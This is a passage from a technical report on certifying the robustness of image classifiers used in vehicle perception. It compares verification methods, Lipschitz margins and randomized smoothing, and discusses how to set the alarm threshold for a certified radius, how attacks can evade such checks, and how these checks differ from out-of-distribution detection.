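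Current programs combine the splitting with linear bounds, a method called branch and bound. They compute a linear bound for each case, discard the case if the bound is positive, and otherwise split another neuron. Ladner and colleagues report that such programs performed best in the 2026 verification competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of 3,373 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182. A deliberately simple entrant, which tried an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, proved 544. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the simple program covered fewer of the benchmarks, and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the images that linear bounds alone could certify.

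These improvements don't remove the exponential worst case. The competition includes a set of networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true and false values can be assigned to variables so that a list of conditions, each on three variables, is satisfied. Each variable becomes one input to the network, and a set of input values that violates the network's property exists only if the conditions have a solution. An exact checker that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known algorithm does in the worst case.

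Even though perception networks are not designed to be hard to verify, a verifier cannot settle some frames in the time allowed. Ladner and colleagues describe a test in which α,β-CROWN checked a seven-layer convolutional network, trained to be easy to certify, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to two grey levels. It proved that the network's answer stayed correct for 66.04% of the images and reached its 1,000-second limit on 6.58%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, but the proven share fell to 60.28% and timeouts rose to 14.33%. The timeouts are numerous enough to account for the whole fall, so the figures do not show that the wider network is less robust.

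### Lipschitz margins

Interval bounds, linear bounds and exact search all start afresh with each frame. A Lipschitz margin moves nearly all the work to a single calculation before deployment, which bounds how steeply the gap between two class scores can change anywhere in the input space. Tobler and colleagues set out the derivation in a form that a computer can check. Take two frames at a Euclidean distance d from each other and follow them through the network:

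- Multiplying by a weight matrix M leaves the two results at most ‖M‖ × d apart. The number ‖M‖, the operator norm, is the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector.
- ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so it cannot increase the distance.
- After all the hidden layers, the distance is at most d times the product of their operator norms.
- The gap between the scores of classes j and i is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, plus a constant. Its weights are row j of the final matrix minus row i, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most the length of that difference times the distance reached so far.

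Multiplying these factors together gives a number L for each pair of classes. No change of length ε can alter the gap by more than ε × L, so the answer j is safe if

score of j − score of i > ε × L, for every rival i.

Dividing the gap by L gives the certified radius without a binary search. A gap of 1.2 with L = 6 gives a radius of 0.2. As with a linear classifier, the frame's certified radius is the smallest over all rival classes, which may not be the runner-up's.

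In the two-input network, the first layer has an operator norm of √2 and the difference between the last layer's rows has a length of √2, so L is 2 and the radius is 0.25/2 = 0.125. This happens to be the exact Euclidean radius. In deeper networks the product is usually too large, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most.

A Euclidean radius gives a weak guarantee when every pixel may change independently. Changing both inputs by 0.088 gives a Euclidean length of 0.125, so this certificate covers changes of only 0.088 per input, compared with 0.117 for linear bounds. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, found that the corresponding product bound for the largest pixel change is also loose.

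The check adds almost no computation at runtime. The forward pass has already produced the scores, so a sign classifier with 43 classes needs only 42 subtractions, each followed by a comparison with a stored number. Leino and colleagues build the check into the network by giving the "no answer" output its own score, which is the highest score any rival class could have after the worst change the bound allows.

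The stored numbers have to be true upper limits. Leino and colleagues estimate operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches. No vector stretches by more than the operator norm, so a calculation that stops early gives a value that is too small, and the resulting certificates may be false. Tobler and colleagues therefore use a slower method whose result is never below the true norm. The slower speed doesn't matter because the program runs the method only once, after training.

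Loose bounds are a more serious problem on ordinary networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound on the order of ten million. Dividing a gap of 1.2 by that bound gives a radius of about one ten-millionth. Yet the steepest slopes they could find near the test images averaged only 96, so most of the bound comes from the crude product or from steep regions far from any real image.

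The remedy is to train the network with the "no answer" output in place, so that it is penalized for every image it cannot certify. The bound on the resulting network was 15.8. At a radius of 0.14, the trained network gave a correct and certified answer on 58.4% of test images, compared with 0.0% for the ordinary network. Its plain accuracy, before any frame was flagged, was 77.0%, down from 85.7% for the ordinary network.

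A bound on the slope near one frame could be much smaller than a global bound, but the program would have to compute it anew for each frame. Leino and colleagues prove that this extra computation is unnecessary in principle, because for any finite set of images that a local bound can certify, some other classifier gives the same answers and certifies them all with a global bound. They prove only that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it. On their CIFAR-10 network, the steepest slopes they found near the test images averaged 3.7, well below the global bound of 15.8, so local bounds might still certify more images.

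The same stored numbers can certify a group of classes. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, let the network return several top classes when no change within ε can bring an outside class into the group. Suppose a detector's classifier gives "lorry" a score of 4.0, "bus" 3.8 and "pedestrian" 1.0, and ε × L is 0.6 for each pair. The lead of 0.2 is too small to certify "lorry" alone, but both vehicles lead "pedestrian" by at least 2.8, so the check can certify "lorry or bus". This is as useful as a single class if the car responds to both in the same way. The builder can also specify in advance which classes may form a group. Leino and Fredrikson used this method to certify a safety property of a collision-avoidance network in one forward pass, where earlier exact methods had needed hours.

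### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, whereas all the methods above need its weights and a rule for each type of layer. It makes many copies of the frame and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ independently to each pixel value. It then classifies each copy with the network and takes the most frequent class as the answer. The network f and this voting procedure together form a new classifier, g, whose answer changes more gradually than that of f.

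Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard algorithm:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true vote share, so that p is too high with probability at most α.
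4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise return no answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. Step 2 uses fresh copies because reusing the first ones would inflate the estimated share of a class that won the first vote partly by luck. Suppose σ is 0.25 and 950 of 1,000 votes agree. At α = 0.001, the lower bound on the share is 0.925, Φ⁻¹(0.925) is 1.44, and the certified Euclidean radius is 0.36.

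The formula comes from working out how many votes the candidate could lose if the frame moved. Moving the frame by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all networks that give the candidate a share p around x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Along that direction, the noise is a one-dimensional normal distribution and the boundary lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the candidate's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter also prove that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the network might have such a flat boundary.

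The number of samples limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n votes agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 only slowly. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.50σ with 100 samples, 2.70σ with 2,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. Going from 2,000 to 100,000 samples, a fiftyfold increase, increases the radius by only 41%.

For a small radius, extra samples mainly help frames with a less decisive vote. Certifying a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5 requires a lower bound of 0.61. With α at 0.001, a frame needs 77 of 100 votes to reach that bound, about 64% of 2,000 votes, or just under 62% of 100,000. Frames with at least 77% of the vote therefore pass even with 100 samples, and only frames between about 62% and 77% benefit from more.

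The failure probability α applies to each frame separately, so at 30 frames a second, α = 0.001 allows an average of up to 108 false certificates an hour. Lowering α to 10⁻⁸ reduces that limit to about one false certificate in 900 hours, while the largest certifiable radius with 2,000 samples falls only from 2.70σ to 2.36σ.

The certificate applies only to g, so the vehicle has to act on the vote among the noisy copies and accept the accuracy of g. If it acts on the original network's answer for the plain frame instead, the certificate does not protect it, because f may change its answer very close to x even when the vote hardly changes. Noise at σ = 0.25 is heavy, corresponding to 64 grey levels on every pixel value, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained their networks on noisy images. On ImageNet, g classified 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. More noise allows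 larger radii but lowers accuracy, and a builder has to choose σ before training.

High resolution helps because averaging blocks of four by four pixels reduces the noise in each block to a quarter. An image four times as wide and high can therefore tolerate four times the noise with about the same loss of content. The certifiable Euclidean radius can then grow in proportion to the image's width and height, so the change it allows per pixel stays the same instead of shrinking. This should help with large objects in a driving camera's image, but not with a distant sign only a few pixels wide, which has too few pixels to average.

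### Comparing the methods

No benchmark covers all five methods, but some pairs share a test. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14, Leino and colleagues list smoothing at 64.2% correct and certified, compared with 58.4% for their one-pass network. The difference is wider on ImageNet, where Zargarbashi and colleagues obtained their 56.08% by smoothing with 2,000 forward passes per image, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. They list 35.0% for a one-pass Lipschitz method from 2023 with a somewhat different network. If the vehicle has time for the additional passes, they therefore improve certified accuracy considerably.

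Parameter counts are an unreliable guide to what a method can handle. The 2026 competition included a 138-million-parameter image classifier, but some of the properties checked on it allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons uncertain. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network now common in perception, had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The relevant measure for a driving stack is the size of the largest network each method has certified when the whole image may change. The percentages below come from different datasets and radii, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

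| Method | Guarantee | Access needed | Forward passes per frame | Largest network shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Proof, often too loose | Weights; training for tight bounds | About 2 | Residual network on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, about 6% correct and certified (2018) |
| Linear bounds | Proof, tighter | Weights; lines for every layer type | Roughly layers × neurons per layer, if fully connected | Residual networks of up to 3.8 million parameters on 32 × 32 images (in the 2026 competition) |
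| Exact search | Proof or counterexample, if it finishes | As for linear bounds | Exponential in the worst case | Widened seven-layer network on 64 × 64 images, 28.35% correct and certified (2026) |
| Lipschitz margin | Proof, Euclidean distance | Weights, once; special training | 1, including the answer | Segmentation network on 1,024 × 1,024 street images, 81.80% of pixels correct and certified (2025) |
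| Randomized smoothing | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier only | Ability to run the network; training with noise | About 2,000 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 70.06% of images certified (2026) |

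## Setting the alarm threshold

Once a program can compute a radius for each frame, the builder has to decide how small a radius should raise an alarm. If the check only has to cover a known disturbance, such as measured sensor noise, the threshold is the largest disturbance expected. The builder may also want the alarm to catch the network's mistakes. A certificate can't guarantee this because its proof never uses the correct answer, so experiments are needed to find out whether wrong answers tend to have small radii and how many correct answers a threshold would also flag.

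### Radii of right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such experiment. They used two sets of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST (28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10, and measured distance as the largest change to any pixel value. For each of their three main networks they took the first 100 test images in each of six categories. Two were correct answers and natural errors, meaning unaltered images that the network got wrong. The other four came from successful attacks:

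- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's error. Steps of 0.1 and 0.05 made up two categories.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) uses the network's weights to search for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- HopSkipJump also searches for a small change but needs only the network's answers.

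Exact radii could be computed for the 100-neuron digit classifier, which was right on 95.82% of test images. Correct answers had much larger radii than any other category. The faster, incomplete program showed the same separation, with an average radius of 0.0227 for the first ten correct images and 0.0056 for the first ten natural errors.

The main detection results come from a convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy. Only the incomplete program finished on this network. The table gives the percentage of images flagged at each threshold.

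| Threshold | Correct answers | Natural errors | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.05 | C&W | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 27 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 28 | 42 | 57 | 77 | 100 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 87 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.008 | 2 | 66 | 88 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.012 | 8 | 89 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
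| 0.016 | 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A threshold of 0.010, or two and a half grey levels, caught three quarters of the natural errors and flagged 3% of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with 100 random images per category, and the threshold caught 80% and flagged 4%. The repeat adds little evidence about natural errors, because the network made only 138 errors on the 10,000 test images, so the two samples of 100 must share at least 62.

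The attack columns mostly reflect how far each attack moved the image. C&W and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the decision boundary, where the radius is close to zero. FGSM takes a step of fixed length and can land well beyond the boundary. The longer step was harder to detect.

The method worked less well on CIFAR-10. The network classified 73.66% of images correctly, and the average radius was 0.0017 for correct answers, 0.0009 for natural errors and 0.0017 for FGSM images with a step of 0.1. In two variants of this network with other activation functions, the FGSM images had slightly larger average radii than the correct answers. Liu and colleagues blame the network's low accuracy for the weaker results, but they could not test this because more accurate CIFAR-10 networks used layers that their verifier did not support. Loose bounds could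 also have obscured the difference in radii.

Later work supports the basic pattern on larger networks. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated radii by attack, which gives an upper limit and not a certificate. Natural errors generally had smaller radii than correct answers on two large CIFAR-10 networks and an ImageNet vision transformer. For a ResNet-18, a smaller image network, the median radius was 0.00089 for correct answers and 0.00017 for errors. Both medians are below a quarter of a grey level, so a threshold of 0.010 would be useless for that network.

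### What a flag is worth

The detection percentages do not show how rare errors are. In 10,000 digit images, the convolutional network gets 138 wrong and 9,862 right. At a threshold of 0.010, the check flags about 104 of the errors and 296 of the correct answers. The flagged images make up 4.0% of the total, and only 26% of them are real errors. About 34 errors remain among the 9,600 images that pass, so the error rate falls from 1.38% across all images to 0.36% among those accepted.

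| Threshold | All images flagged | Flags that are real errors | Error rate among images that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0.7% | 100% | 0.71% |
| 0.008 | 2.9% | 32% | 0.48% |
| 0.010 | 4.0% | 26% | 0.36% |
| 0.012 | 9.1% | 13% | 0.17% |
| 0.014 | 14.2% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 0.016 | 25.0% | 6% | none observed |

A builder can choose between these rows by comparing how many false alarms each step adds for every further error caught. Raising the threshold from 0.008 to 0.010 adds about 8, raising it from 0.010 to 0.012 adds 26, and raising it from 0.014 to 0.016 adds more than 260. The builder should stop raising the threshold when preventing one more error no longer justifies that many unnecessary fallbacks.

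These figures are rough because they rest on 100 correct images. Three flags in 100 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the share of flags that are real errors could be as high as 63% or as low as 11%. The 100% in the top row means only that none of the 100 correct images scored below 0.006.

As the network gets more accurate, each flag is less likely to mark a real error. If a sign classifier were wrong on 0.1% of frames and the check still flagged 75% of errors and 3% of correct answers, only one flag in 41 would mark a real error. At a camera's frame rate, flagging 3% of correct answers also means a false alarm every second or so, which the fallback has to handle.

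### Taking the threshold from measured radii

Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the highest rate of false alarms the application can tolerate. An engineer would compute the radii of many correctly classified frames that the network did not train on, sort them, and set the threshold so that the tolerated share of them lies below it. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within 0.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 12,000 independent frames. Neighbouring frames from a recorded drive look alike, so a recording must contain many more.

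If the radii followed a known distribution, fewer frames would be enough. Liu and colleagues tested the radii of 100 correct images on each of 34 networks and report that the radii fitted a normal distribution for 25 networks and did not for 9. Their stated criterion for normality was a p-value above 0.05, but by that criterion their listed p-values give 22 and 12. The published counts match a cut-off of 0.01. Passing the test is weak evidence of normality in any case, since a test on 100 values can easily miss a moderate departure from it.

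In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured radii with a complete verifier and found a different distribution. For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius is normally distributed. The radii of most networks trained on attacked images did not follow this distribution.

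The threshold can vary greatly with the distribution assumed for the radii. Suppose the radii of correct answers average 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.012, and the builder accepts 3% false alarms. A normal distribution puts the threshold at −0.003, which is impossible for a distance, while a log-normal one puts it at 0.006. The builder can avoid assuming a distribution by sorting the measured radii and setting the threshold at the 3rd percentile.

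Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between the radii of training and test images. This is encouraging for a threshold set before deployment. However, both sets came from the same source, and a new camera or bad weather might shift the radii. The study included only correctly classified images, so it does not test whether small radii reveal errors. It also covered traffic signs, but complete verification was too slow on those images to give reliable distributions of radii.

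A threshold is also specific to one trained network. When Yan and Weng trained their ResNet-18 on attacked images, the median radius rose from 0.00089 to 0.0033 for correct answers and from 0.00017 to 0.00049 for errors. A threshold of 0.0005 would have separated the two medians before retraining, but afterwards nearly half of the errors would have had radii above it.

### Why the check flags correct answers

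Loose bounds cause some false alarms. If every bound were too small by the same factor, a builder interested only in finding errors could lower the threshold by that factor and flag the same frames as with exact bounds. Uneven looseness does more harm because it changes how the frames rank by robustness. A frame with a true radius of 0.020 may get a computed radius of 0.009, while one with a true radius of 0.012 gets a tight bound of 0.012. A threshold of 0.010 then flags only the first frame, even though it is more robust.

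Some correct answers lie near a boundary. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) points out that even a perfect classifier would have such inputs. A speed-limit sign half covered by snow might be an example. With a perfect classifier, every flag would be a false alarm, however accurately the program computed the radius. Certifying a group of classes can avoid some of these flags.

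The threshold may also be larger than any disturbance the camera will encounter. Liu and colleagues chose 0.010 because it separated right from wrong answers on digits, without basing it on the size of changes a sensor produces. Random noise of two or three grey levels rarely pushes an image directly toward the decision boundary, so the classifier's answer would stay the same for many of the flagged frames in ordinary use. A builder concerned only with noise could lower the threshold to 0.006, which flagged none of the 100 correctly classified images, but half of the natural errors would then go unflagged.

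Exact checking removes only the false alarms caused by loose bounds. An engineer can estimate how many there are by running an attack on each correctly classified test frame that the check flagged. If the attack changes the network's answer by altering the input by no more than ε, a loose bound did not cause the flag, and the engineer can compare the size of that alteration with measured disturbances. If the attack fails, only an exact check can determine whether the frame is robust. Where attackers are a concern, a flag on a fragile frame is useful even though it counts as a false alarm because the network's answer was right.

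### Radius against confidence

Every classifier already produces a confidence value that can warn of errors. The softmax function turns the classifier's scores into probabilities, and the probability of the chosen class serves as its confidence. This takes almost no computation, so a radius used to find errors should do better than confidence. Liu and colleagues did not compare the two.

For two of the methods in the report, setting a threshold on the certified radius is equivalent, or nearly so, to setting one on the margin or the vote share. With one Lipschitz constant L for the whole network, the certified radius is the margin divided by √2 × L, so it ranks frames exactly as the margin does. If L is 5, a check at a radius of 0.1 flags the frames with a margin below 0.71. Using separate constants for each pair of classes can change the order slightly. Under randomized smoothing, the radius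 depends only on the vote share. At σ = 0.25, requiring a radius of 0.14 is the same as requiring a lower bound of 71% on the share. In both cases the certificate adds a guarantee about altered frames, but it is no better at finding wrong answers than the margin or the vote share.

The true radius can rank frames differently from the margin, because a network may be steeper around one frame than around another. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, prove that a margin threshold can replace every radius threshold without error only if the two rank all inputs in the same order. They compared margins with estimated radii for networks trained to resist attacks. The correlation reached 0.86, and it was strong for all but two of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks they plotted. (CIFAR-100 has similar images in 100 classes.) When the correlation is strong,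 the margin identifies most of the fragile frames. A builder has to measure the correlation for each network, since a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that it is strong. The constant limits how large the margin can be at a given radius, but a frame with a large radius may still have a small margin.

Yan and Weng compared radius and confidence directly as ways to find natural errors. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the estimated radius scored 0.926 and confidence 0.898. They then trained networks to move correct training images away from the boundary and misclassified ones towards it, with these results:

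| Test | AUROC, radius | AUROC, confidence | Correct answers flagged to catch 95% of errors, radius | The same, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.959 | 0.937 | 13.7% | 33.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.948 | 0.941 | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 34.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.868 | 53.1% | 47.4% |

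The radius was better on CIFAR-10, about equal on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet, which is the closest of the three to a driving camera's images in size and variety. The 33.8% figure varied by about 20 percentage points between runs, so the largest gap in the table is uncertain. Even in the best case, a threshold that catches 95% of errors would produce about six false alarms for every real one, because the WideResNet-28 was right on 97.6% of CIFAR-10 images and left few errors to catch.

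Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, explain why stability often adds so little. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a two-degree rotation, slight noise and a slight blur, and recorded whether the answer and its confidence stayed the same, rather than computing radii. A change can alter the answer only if it moves the scores far enough to close the margin. Stability therefore provides new information only if the scores move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same margin.

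Kalita and Singh grouped unaltered images by margin and found that, within each group, how far the output moved under mild changes separated right from wrong predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Over 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, their stability score reached an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence. These numbers do not carry over to a robustness radius, which concerns the worst change rather than a mild one. But a builder can run the same test on the radius by grouping frames by margin and checking whether it still separates right from wrong predictions within each group.

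Stability helps more when something has corrupted the confidence score. An attack that changed each pixel by at most two grey levels made the network assign very high confidence to its wrong answers. Confidence then separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, while the stability score reached 0.83. On noisy images, checking whether the answer survived a slight blur found errors with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.75 for the margin. But combining stability with confidence gained almost nothing on noise unless Kalita and Singh had fitted the detector on labelled examples of similar noise, which a vehicle in unfamiliar weather would not have.

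They also set a margin threshold that carries a statistical guarantee and needs no Lipschitz constant. On a set of unlabelled images, they measured how far the six changes moved the scores, then chose the threshold so that there is at most a 5% chance that an image both passes and is classified differently under any of the changes. In 84 runs, the highest observed rate was 0.3%. Only 23.2% of the images passed, and 98.9% of those were correctly classified, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee applies only to those six changes and to images like the ones used to set the threshold.

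### Attackers who aim for large radii

The attacks in the first experiment were not designed to evade the check. Liu and colleagues recognised that an attacker who knew about the check might look for inputs that produce wrong answers with large radii, but they thought such inputs would be hard to find for an accurate network.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that networks with randomized smoothing mislabelled them but still gave them large certified radii. The changes were far larger than the certified distance but smooth enough to be hard to notice. The certificates were still true, because they guarantee only that the label stays the same within the radius, not that it is correct. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the mean certified radius was 0.47 for unaltered images and 0.65 for the mislabelled ones. No threshold can fix this, because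 one high enough to flag most of the attacked images would also flag most of the unaltered ones.

ImageNet was harder to attack. At σ = 0.25 the two mean radii were almost equal, and at σ = 0.5 the mislabelled images had a mean radius of 0.38, compared with 0.61 for unaltered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues say that their attack gives larger radii on average for every network and noise level, but their ImageNet figures contradict this. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes to save computation, so a full search might have found larger radii.

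An attacker who can alter an image only slightly succeeds less often when also trying to evade a check. Kalita and Singh tested an attack limited to four grey levels per pixel that also aimed for stability under their six changes. With a strong emphasis on stability, the attacked images looked more stable than clean ones, but the attack changed the network's answer in only 6% of cases, down from 98%. With a weaker emphasis, the attack succeeded in 70% of cases and still made detection less reliable, lowering the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.67. They did not test other ways of combining the two aims, which might be stronger.

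Liu and colleagues proposed a defence based on their normal-distribution finding. The program keeps the radii of the last 50 accepted images. It accepts a new image if its radius is at least 0.014 or if adding that radius to the stored ones hardly lowers the p-value of the normality test. They tested this on 100 correctly classified images, one image misclassified without an attack, and 400 attacked images. When the images arrived in sequence, it rejected every misclassified image and 3 correctly classified ones.

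In random order, it rejected an average of 5 correct images, and the result for attacked images was worse. The paper does not make clear whether 28 of the 400 got through or only 28 were stopped. Either way, the plain threshold of 0.014 was the better detector, because it alone rejected every wrong answer in the same test, though it also rejected 13 correct images. Random order is also closer to road conditions, where a single altered sign may appear among thousands of ordinary frames.

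### The cost of withholding an answer

A check that flags frames turns the network into a classifier that can abstain. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that abstaining can provide protection that no placement of the decision boundaries could. The paper's attacker can move an input's features, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, any distance along a random direction. A classifier that always answers must divide the whole feature space among its classes, so at least one class gets no more than half of any very large ball. For nearly all inputs of that class, a random direction leads to a wrong answer with a probability of almost one half.

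A classifier that abstains unless a training example lies close to the input can resist this attacker if the classes are far enough apart. Reducing the maximum allowed distance makes the classifier more robust but also makes it abstain more often. The result shows that abstaining can be valuable, but it does not show how much a vehicle would gain, because real attackers face different limits from this one.

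Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that the cost is unavoidable for a problem with two classes. They define two quantities:

- nominal error: the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on
- adversarial error: the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining

If the classifier starts to abstain on an additional region of inputs, any correct answers it used to give there now count towards the nominal error, and any attacked inputs it used to get wrong there no longer count towards the adversarial error. As long as both kinds of input occur in the region, the nominal error rises and the adversarial error falls, whichever method chose the region.

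The result depends on counting an abstention as an error. At a threshold of 0.010, the digit network's nominal error rises from 1.38% to 4.34% because the check withholds correct answers for 2.96% of all images. The error rate among accepted answers falls to 0.36%. Evaluating a check requires both figures, since the first describes how often the vehicle loses a usable answer and the second how often it acts on a wrong one.

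The theorem does not specify how steep the trade-off is, and a good choice of region can make the trade-off much better. For inputs described by a single number, Al Makdah and colleagues show that every edge of the best region has the same ratio of attack errors prevented to correct answers lost. Finding that region requires knowing how attacks change the distribution of inputs, which a builder can only guess.

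They also tested four digit classifiers that abstained when their confidence was below a threshold. For the classifier with the loosest limit on its Lipschitz constant, 300, the abstain region grew slowly to a tenth of the input space as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.95, then grew to cover the whole space as the threshold rose to 1. With a limit of 5, the region grew almost evenly as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 1. If a builder set the threshold near 1 on the network with the limit of 300, a slight drop in confidence, such as a new camera might cause, could multiply the number of flags.

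## How the check differs from out-of-distribution detection

A robustness check compares a frame with slightly altered versions of itself. It makes no comparison with the training data, so it can pass a frame unlike anything the network has learned from. Finding such frames is the purpose of out-of-distribution detection. Both kinds of program run beside the network and raise an alarm about a single frame, which makes them easy to confuse, but they answer different questions:

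- Would the network's answer survive any small change to this frame?
- Does this frame resemble the data used to train the network?

The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Large radius: the answer survives small changes | Small radius: a small change could switch the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar frame** | A clear speed-limit sign at close range. Neither detector raises an alarm. | A speed-limit sign so far away that 50 and 80 look alike. Only the robustness check raises an alarm. |
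| **Unfamiliar frame** | A mattress lying in the lane, confidently labelled as road. Only the out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm. | A flooded junction at night, where "road" barely outscores "water". Both detectors raise an alarm. |

The table assumes that both detectors work perfectly. Even then, a clear, familiar sign that the network misreads can pass both, and a foreign sign can raise an alarm although the network reads it correctly.

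Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" differently. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) reserves it for monitors that examine only the input. It puts monitors that use the network's internal values or output in a second group, because a strange internal value may come from a strange frame or from a network that mishandles an ordinary one. By that definition, a robustness check belongs in the second group, and so do most of the programs that other papers call out-of-distribution detectors.

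### Why an unfamiliar frame can have a large radius

One might expect a network to be undecided about a strange input and therefore close to a decision boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that far from the data the opposite usually happens. Their argument has three steps:

- A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
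- Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor β. The path is a straight line, so it cannot return to a convex region it has left. As there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
- In that last region, the margin is β × (w·x) + b, where w is the difference between the weights of the top two classes. The weights no longer change, so the margin grows in proportion to β.

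The only exceptions are special directions and regions in which two classes have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. They state their result for softmax confidence, which approaches 100% along almost every such line. The same reasoning extends to the radius that a Lipschitz check certifies, which grows with the margin because a network with finitely many regions has a finite Lipschitz constant L.

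The effect occurs in the two-input network used earlier to compare the bounds. When the frame (0.6, 0.4) is multiplied by β, the network's margin is 0.8β − 0.55 and L is 2.

| β | Input | Margin | Euclidean radius | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 56% |
| 1.67 | (1.0, 0.67) | 0.78 | 0.39 | 69% |
| 10 | (6, 4) | 7.45 | 3.7 | 99.9% |

If the network had trained only on frames close to (0.6, 0.4), the input (6, 4) would be the least familiar of the three, yet it has by far the largest radius. The input (6, 4) is not a possible image because pixel values stop at 1, and Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images for the same reason. But the radius still triples within the permitted range.

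A network can also give confident answers to unfamiliar real images. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 95% confidence. That confidence requires a margin of at least 2.9, which would certify a Euclidean radius of 0.42 on a network with a Lipschitz constant of 5. An ordinary digit network probably has a much larger constant, so this figure only illustrates how a shirt could pass the check as a digit.

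Liu and colleagues, whose experiment first suggested using the radius to find errors, considered only inputs that belong to one of the network's classes, an assumption they describe as practical. It is reasonable for a set of digits, but a road can contain mattresses, escaped animals and fallen loads, which may fit none of the classes. Their finding that wrong answers have small radii therefore does not show that the radius would be small for a frame that fits no class.

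Training can reduce the problem. Hein and colleagues made half of each training batch out of noise images. For each noise image, they searched within 0.3 of every pixel value for the version that made the network most confident, and penalized that confidence. The network became less confident on noise and on pictures from unrelated datasets. When confidence is low, the class scores are nearly equal and the margin is small, so a Lipschitz check on such a network would flag more unfamiliar frames. Their tests used small images, so a builder would have to test whether the benefit extends to street scenes.

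### Distances, ranges and patterns in the network's features

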